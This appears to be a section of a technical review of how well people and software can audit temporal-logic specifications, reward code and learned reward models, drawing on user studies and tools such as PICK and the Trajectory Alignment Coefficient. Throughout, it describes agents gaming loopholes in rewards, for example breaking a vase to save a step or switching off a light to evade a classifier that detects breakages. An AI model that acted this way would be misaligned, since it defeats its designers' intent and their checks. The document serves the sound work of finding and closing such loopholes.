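A designer can inspect a formula before training starts, but this prevents gaming only if the designer notices the unwanted runs that the formula accepts. Researchers often assume that people can do this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

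### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, some from a university's pool of volunteers from the general public and others from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a map for a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification, written in signal temporal logic, for the blue team's moves. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win, allowed plans that lost, or was impossible to satisfy.

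Answering correctly meant considering every plan that the specification accepted. For example, suppose a blue player starts at home, and the specification (leaving out time limits) is

F flag ∧ F home ∧ G ¬red

The player can satisfy the specification by walking to the flag and staying there, because F home is true from the first step. Someone who pictures the player fetching the flag and carrying it home may wrongly conclude that the specification guarantees a win.

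Each participant judged 30 specifications and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the specifications in the study were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants were right more often than not about valid specifications, but they tended to misjudge specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Approving a specification that allows losing plans is the more dangerous mistake for training, because an agent can game it.

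A reviewer with this bias removes few loopholes. Suppose half of a team's draft specifications have a loophole, and the reviewer approves 80% of the sound drafts and 60% of the faulty ones. Then 43% of the approved specifications still have a loophole.

A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Participants were more confident when they were right, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, which is negligible in practice. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, although a modest difference could go undetected in a group this small.

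Participants who were more familiar with formal methods were more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.28. The study presented specifications in three formats: a raw formula, indented English text and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, though people made slightly more mistakes on complex specifications. The specifications were not very long, with 17 to 49 symbols each.

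Siu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Vinter and colleagues on Z, another specification language. Computer scientists trained in Z sometimes used everyday rules of thumb instead of logical reasoning, especially when a specification referred to real things. Names such as *mess* and *clean* might similarly lead people reading the office robot's formula to judge it by what they know about cleaning, even though the formula doesn't contain that knowledge.

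### Recurring mistakes

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with LTL. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist explained the logic incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran four rounds of tests over two years, with 90, 57 and 11 students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. They used the first round to develop questions for the later ones, and most of these questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

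Participants in the later rounds described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and decided whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The two groups of students were wrong 23% and 24% of the time when describing formulas, and the researchers 15%. Writing formulas was harder, with both groups of students wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%.

One sentence to translate required the red light to be on at exactly one step, which could come at any point in the trace. A common wrong answer was

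F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

Suppose the light is on at step 1, off at step 2, on at step 3 and off from then on. At step 3 the light is on and never comes on again, so the formula is true, although the light has been on twice. The formula describes only the last time the light is on. A correct version also keeps the light off beforehand:

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

Twelve students in the second round and three in the fourth made this mistake, and so did some of the researchers. They seem to have assumed that F refers to the first step at which the light is on. If *red* meant that a robot was in the server room, someone who made this mistake and wanted a single visit would have written a formula that allows any number of visits.

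An author who misunderstands F when writing a formula will probably still misunderstand it when checking, so rereading may not help. A colleague with the same misconception would also approve the formula.

### Mistakes about finite traces

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested people on LTLf as well as LTL in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Their participants included students and people attending a research symposium on finite-trace logics, some of whom may have passed the test on to colleagues. The table shows how often each group was wrong.

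| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students in a UK course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students in the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students in a US course, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students in the same US course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. The experts at the symposium also had only 15 minutes, which may have led them to rush. But every group was most accurate when judging traces and least accurate when writing formulas.

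Another question asked people to describe this formula in LTLf:

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

On an infinite trace, the formula means that whenever the red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes on again at the step after. On a finite trace, the formula is true only if the light never comes on, because each step with the light on requires the light to be on again two steps later, and the trace eventually ends. Seven answers missed this, including one from the symposium. A designer who approved the formula as a description of a blinking light would train an agent that could satisfy it only vacuously.

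Whether a misreading can hide a loophole depends on its direction. These examples are based on mistakes from both studies:

| Formula | Misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| mess → F clean | Every mess is followed by a clean floor | Only a mess at the first step matters |
| X X red | The light is on for the first three steps | The light is on at the third step |
| motor_on U arrived | The motor must stop on arrival | The motor may keep running |
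| red U green | The green light may never come on | The green light must come on |

Someone who misreads "red U green" thinks the formula is weaker than it is, so they are more likely to add an unnecessary clause than to miss a loophole. In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 made this mistake. The other misreadings make a formula seem stricter than it is, so a reviewer who makes one may approve a formula with a loophole.

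*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes the LTL Tutor, a free online tool that uses this catalogue of mistakes for teaching. It rewrites a correct formula as someone with a known misconception might, which gives plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice question. If a learner picks one, the tutor explains the likely misconception and shows a trace that contradicts it. It chooses later questions based on the mistakes the learner seems prone to. This could help people writing formulas who misunderstand an operator, but not those who have forgotten a requirement.

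### A notation built from subtasks

Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, report better results with a different notation. It breaks a long LTLf formula into named subtasks and uses a short formula to combine them. In one of their tasks, a robot arm places a circular block, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. With the subtasks defined separately, the top-level formula is

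F(circle ∧ F(diamond_and_star ∧ F heart))

Twenty-five people recruited online, all with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, received a short introduction to temporal logic. They then read eight specifications, four in a hierarchical notation and four in the standard one, and matched each to one of four English instructions. They chose correctly 86.3% of the time with the hierarchical notation and 65.0% with the standard one, and took an average of 47.1 seconds instead of 78.3.

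These figures exclude five participants, because Luo and Liu dropped responses with low accuracy on the same questions. If those five had guessed at random, the scores for all 25 would have been lower, at about 74% and 57%, but the hierarchical notation would still have done better.

Luo and Liu acknowledge that the paired formulas were also not equivalent. For the task with four blocks, the standard formula forbids the robot from picking up the diamond until it has placed the circle. The hierarchical notation lets a robot that can carry several blocks pick up the diamond first, as long as it doesn't finish the diamond and star before the circle. Someone could match such a formula to the right English instruction without noticing this difference.

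Siu and colleagues found no significant benefit from changing the format, but they only displayed the same specification in different ways, whereas Luo and Liu reorganised it. Luo and Liu also gave people an easier task, choosing the best of four descriptions, while Siu and colleagues asked them to decide whether a specification accepts any bad plan. Luo and Liu's study therefore supports using named subtasks to make a formula's general purpose clearer, but it doesn't show that named subtasks help people find loopholes.

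### Judging traces instead of formulas

People judge traces more accurately than they write formulas, so a tool can ask them about traces. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool for people who ask a language model to write a formula.

The tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas, usually about four. It finds traces that satisfy some candidates and violate others, and the user marks each trace as acceptable or not. For the sentence about the red light, it could show the trace in which the light comes on twice. A user who rejects this trace votes against the faulty formula without having to read it. A candidate is eliminated after two votes against it, and needs at least one vote in its favour to be selected.

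Sometimes the user eliminates every candidate, which is also useful because it suggests that the language model mistranslated the request or that the user's wishes are inconsistent. A user who had accepted the model's first formula might never have discovered either problem.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested PICK on LTL, access-control policies and regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. PICK significantly improved accuracy on the policies and regular expressions. On LTL, novices who used it did as well as people trained in the logic.

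According to *Eventually, Understanding*, participants in the LTL study knew almost nothing about LTL and saw only traces. The candidates were formulas people had written in the earlier studies of misconceptions. A typical participant judged 8 traces when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine, which seems a reasonable amount of work for an important specification.

People still misjudge individual traces. An early version of PICK eliminated a candidate after a single vote against it, and many participants ended up with no candidates left. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace judgements from Greenman and colleagues' 2022 study and found signs that people had more trouble recognising a violation than a success.

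More seriously, PICK can reveal only differences between its candidates. Suppose someone asks for a robot that reaches the kitchen, and every candidate leaves out the vase. The traces won't include the vase either, so the user can judge them all correctly and still choose a formula that lets the robot break it.

### From test questions to training objectives

The capture-the-flag test is the closest of these tasks to checking a training objective, because participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification was acceptable. A designer needs to answer the same question before rewarding an agent for satisfying a formula.

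But the participants already knew the rules for winning, so they only had to compare the specification with a complete statement of the goal. Greenman and colleagues likewise gave people the sentence to translate. An office owner has no such statement and must remember that the robot shouldn't throw away people's papers. None of these tests measured how often people notice an omitted constraint. Participants also didn't have to consider whether the labels would be applied correctly, such as whether a vision system might mistake a rug for a clean floor.

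In other ways, the tests were harder than real work. Participants were new to the capture-the-flag task and earned only 67 cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus for the best score. Siu and colleagues therefore don't treat their results as an estimate of how well people check real robots. They also point out that experts in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. A designer can spend days on a formula, consult colleagues, generate example traces with software and watch the robot. The students using Spectra often noticed bad assumptions by watching the robot.

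A training objective may also have many clauses. Suppose a formula has ten, and a reviewer independently misreads each one 15% of the time, the rate at which the researchers in the 2022 study gave wrong descriptions. The reviewer has about a 20% chance of reading all ten correctly. Many misreadings would be harmless, but an agent can game the formula if even one hides a loophole that it can reach and that earns it more reward.

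The 45% score is therefore good evidence against assuming that people can check a formula just by reading it. It doesn't show that they should hand-craft rewards instead, because none of these studies asked people to find loopholes in a reward for the same task.

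## Auditing formulas, reward code and learned reward models

People often misjudge a formula when they only read it, but auditors can also check it with software. They can test reward code and learned reward models too, so the case for formulas depends on which errors an audit finds in each.

### Automatic checks for formulas

Most automatic checks search for a trace with a particular property, or prove that there isn't one.

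A consistency check looks for any trace that satisfies the formula. Suppose the office robot's dock is in the lobby, and the owner writes F docked ∧ G ¬lobby. No real run can satisfy this formula, but software that treats *docked* and *lobby* as unrelated will still find a satisfying trace. It can detect the contradiction only if someone adds the fact G(docked → lobby).

Realisability is a stricter test than consistency because a controller has to satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. The formula G(mess → X clean) is consistent, since a day without litter satisfies it. But people could drop litter at every step, so no controller can guarantee a clean floor at the next step.

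Both checks catch formulas that are too strict, but neither catches missing requirements. The formula F kitchen, which omits the requirement to keep the vase intact, passes both checks at least as easily as F kitchen ∧ G ¬vase_broken.

An equivalence check, which looks for a trace on which two formulas disagree, catches mistakes in rewriting or translating a formula. It can also compare formulas that two people wrote independently. If each person forgets the vase half the time, there is a 50% chance that the second remembers it when the first forgets. The software can then produce a trace in which the robot reaches the kitchen but the vase is broken. In practice, the chance is probably lower, because people who work together tend to forget the same things.

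Mutation is a software testing technique in which a tester makes a small change to a program. If every test still passes, the tests haven't shown that the changed part matters. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* uses this reasoning to find clauses that made no difference to a successful run's verdict. An auditor can also use it to check a set of example runs. If deleting G ¬stairs from F kitchen ∧ G ¬stairs doesn't change the verdict on any example, the set needs a run that reaches the kitchen by the stairs.

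Mutation normally changes clauses that already exist. A tool could also try adding G ¬p for every proposition p that the labelling function provides but the formula doesn't mention. This would flag the vase if the labelling function had a label for it.

Software can also generate example traces for a person to judge, as PICK does, but a trace can't show a broken vase if no proposition describes it. A video of a simulated run would be more useful if the simulator includes the vase.

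A check can't reveal an unwritten requirement without information from a person or another document. Suppose one owner cares about the vase and another doesn't, and both write F kitchen. Software that receives only the formula must give both owners the same report, so it can't warn the first about an omission without giving the second a false alarm.

### How experts misdesign rewards

Reward code is usually a short function that returns a number at each step. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, write such a function. The agent in their task lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

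Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and could train agents to test them. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right policy. Only 47% still did when the two were as far apart as possible, so 53% of participants had failed to specify the task.

One participant chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
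|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns about 0.3 per step. Suppose instead that the agent goes back and forth between food and water nine steps apart. On each round trip, it walks nine steps hungry and thirsty, walks nine steps back hungry, and eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty again:

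9 × (−1) + 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 = 3.7

Over 28 steps, this is only 0.13 per step. The true figure is lower, because the agent may also get thirsty on its way to the food.

Booth and colleagues attribute mistakes like this to a common habit of choosing rewards by judging how good each state is. They found that 83% of participants did this, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. Someone who writes a formula and trains on a sparse acceptance reward avoids this particular mistake, because there are no per-state rewards to add up.

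Experts usually check a reward by training an agent and watching it. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. This check is unreliable because an agent's performance also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07.

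Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. A disappointing result can therefore lead a designer to replace a sound reward.

### Sanity checks on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks that people can apply to a reward without training an agent, or with little reference to one. They applied the checks to 19 published papers about self-driving cars and examined ten in detail, often after writing to the researchers behind them. Not every paper gave enough information for every check.

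| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| The reward encourages ways of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, as well as good outcomes | 13 of 19 |
| A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| The reward tolerates more crashes per kilometre than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver causes | 9 of 9 |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
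| The paper fully described the reward and the rest of the task | 1 of 10 |

The check on crash rates finds the point at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −50 and staying parked earns 0, as in an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking score equally when

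10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

so p = 5/6. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore drive even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. A penalty of 50 may look severe to a reader who hasn't done this calculation.

Even the most cautious of the nine published rewards would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.)

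These checks are easy to carry out, yet they revealed serious faults in published work. They mostly concern trade-offs between outcomes that the reward already includes. A formula that forbids crashes doesn't trade them off against other outcomes, although a designer who trains on the formula's robustness score can reintroduce that trade-off.

To find missing requirements, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the reward with a list of outcomes that matter. A reward for progress that ignores passengers' experience, for example, may make a car accelerate violently. An auditor can compare a formula with the same kind of list, but this won't reveal requirements missing from the list itself. Official measures also omit important outcomes. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the car or its safety driver turns off automatic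 control, but this measure covers only two of the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues consider important.

### Comparing a reward with people's judgements

Some tools measure how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues point out that methods by Gleave and colleagues and by Wulfe and colleagues need a correct reward for comparison, which a designer usually doesn't have. Their own measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, needs only a person's judgements about which of two runs, or two patterns of behaviour, is better. When there are no ties, it is

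(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In the driving example, a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest receives an average reward of 4, which ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. If a person's preferences match the reward's ranking on the other five of the six comparisons, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and a ranking of 12 example runs, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

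In a later experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the weights on the eight terms of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target in 63% of runs for the six people who saw the coefficient, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants also couldn't add terms, because the study assumed that the eight provided were enough. The study therefore shows that the coefficient can help with badly chosen weights, but not whether it helps people notice that a term is missing.

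The choice of example runs matters too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a tool that proposes new environments in which a draft reward may lead to bad behaviour. In tests with simulated designers, it worked better than choosing environments at random or picking difficult ones. In one case, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles on it, a scenario that a designer looking for hard tests might have skipped.

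### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write reward code, train an agent on it and revise the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do this. Each benchmark comes with a reward, which the researchers call the reference reward. The systems don't have access to it while writing their own code, but some use it to score the trained agents.

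Two of the researchers also watched videos of the agents. On tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two researchers judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To test the reference reward itself, the researchers programmed the robot to hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These programmed policies earned comparable rewards, so the fault was in the reference reward rather than in how the agents learned.

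An auditor can run the same stress test on a formula or a learned reward model. The test requires no training, but someone has to think of a bad behaviour to try.

Watching videos also has limits. A simulated robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's arm earned a high reference reward, but at one point it pressed with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Such force is hard to see on video. The raters' judgements of success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on tasks where a robot arm moves objects, but only 0.36 on tasks that involve helping a patient.

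### What an auditor can learn from a reward model

A learned reward model is usually a neural network, so an auditor learns very little from reading its parameters. The usual test is to measure how often its scores match people's judgments of runs it wasn't trained on.

High agreement can be misleading. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low average test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error rate, there are realistic collections of test data on which a model meets that rate and still leads to a bad policy. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 pairs of runs, and it ranks all of them correctly except for ten in which a broken vase should have decided the ranking. The model is 99% accurate, but an agent trained on it may take the route past the vase every time.

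A model also can't reliably learn about something absent from its training data. Muslimani, Du and colleagues train reward models with a smooth version of their coefficient. They prove that, with error-free judgements and in an idealised limit, all available reward functions that rank every training pair correctly are equally good solutions. If none of the pairs includes a broken vase, the training objective doesn't favour a model that penalises breakages over one that ignores them.

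But learned models can capture requirements that are hard to write down. In the driving simulator Gran Turismo 7, reward models trained with this method reproduced different driving styles more distinctly than models trained in the standard way. Similarly, if people consistently reject runs with broken vases, a model may learn to penalise broken vases even if nobody has mentioned them.

A learned reward model depends on what its raters, human or artificial, can perceive. One system in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses an image-interpreting model to rate an agent's success. The system was less consistent on the humanoid and patient-care tasks, and the researchers suspect that images alone don't contain enough information. They recommend also giving the image-interpreting model relevant measurements, such as speed.

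An auditor who suspects a particular omission can test for it by giving the reward model two recordings that differ only in whether a vase breaks. The penalty for the broken vase is large enough only if it exceeds what an agent could gain by breaking it. If breaking the vase lowers the score by 0.02 and arriving a second sooner raises it by 0.05, an agent can still score higher by knocking the vase over to save a second. Interpretability methods, which try to identify what inside a network affects its output, may find a part that responds to broken objects, but this doesn't tell the auditor whether that part's effect on the score is large enough.

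### One missing requirement in three forms

Take again the robot whose formula, F kitchen, doesn't mention the vase. The route past the vase takes 10 steps, and a safe route takes 11. For the same task, the reward code might be

```
def reward(state):
    if state.room == "kitchen":
        return 1.0
    return -0.01
```

A third version uses a model trained on people's judgements of videos. The table shows what an auditor would see.

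| Test | Formula | Reward code | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the objective | No mention of a vase | No mention of a vase | Nothing readable |
| List what it depends on | *kitchen* | The robot's room | The whole image |
| Evaluate a run that breaks the vase | Satisfied | 0.91, against 0.90 for the safe route | Depends on the training data |

If *kitchen* depends only on the robot's location, it is equally easy to show from the formula and from the code that the vase has no effect. This is harder to show for the learned model, because the vase is in the image and might affect the score. But the learned model is also the only one of the three that might already penalise breaking the vase.

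None of this helps unless the auditor thinks of the vase or sees it break. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient may not draw attention to it. If a person judges 15 pairs of runs and the reward misranks only the pair with the vase, the coefficient is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. If no pair includes the vase, the coefficient could be a perfect 1.

Once the auditor has found the omission, the formula is easiest to repair. The author adds G ¬vase_broken, and software can confirm that the change rules out only runs in which the vase breaks. In the reward code, the author also has to choose a penalty that outweighs the time saved. For the learned model, someone has to collect more judgements and retrain it. Retraining may also change its scores for runs without a vase, so the auditor has to repeat the earlier tests.

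None of this shows how often auditors would find the omission in practice. The capture-the-flag study and the experiment on choosing between rewards used different tasks and participants, so their scores aren't comparable. Neither study planted the same fault in both a formula and a reward. An experiment that did this and also included a learned model would need to count false alarms as well as detections, since an auditor who objects to everything would detect every fault.

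Without such an experiment, we can infer only that formulas make it easier to find contradictions, unintended differences between versions, and runs that violate a known requirement. They offer no comparable advantage in finding a requirement everyone has forgotten.

Some researchers therefore try to make agents cautious about omissions that an audit missed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. If those environments contained no vases, the designer would have written the same reward whether or not they cared about vases. An agent that later encounters a vase should be unsure whether it matters, and so avoid it. The same reasoning could apply to a formula, but the agent must be able to recognise that the vase is new.

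### When a label is a learned model

Adding G ¬vase_broken means the auditor also has to check whatever detects a broken vase. If this is an image classifier, the auditor has to test it much like a learned reward model, and high average accuracy again isn't enough. A classifier that recognises 99% of broken vases but fails whenever the corridor is dark gives an agent an incentive to switch off the light so that a broken vase goes undetected.

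The classifier should still be easier to audit than a model that scores the whole task, because people can usually agree on whether a vase is broken but may disagree about which of two runs is better overall. The auditor can also concentrate on missed breakages, since the agent can exploit them, while a false report of breakage only deprives the agent of a reward it deserved.

The meaning of a label can also change after an audit. AutoSpec, the program that Ambadkar and colleagues built to refine specifications, sometimes shrinks a target region to fit the places the agent has reached. It draws the smallest convex shape around those places and keeps only the part of the original region inside it. The proposition might still be called *kitchen*, although it now covers only the area near the door. This adds no loophole, but an owner who wanted the robot to be able to work throughout the kitchen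 wouldn't discover the change by rereading the formula F kitchen, because its text hasn't changed.
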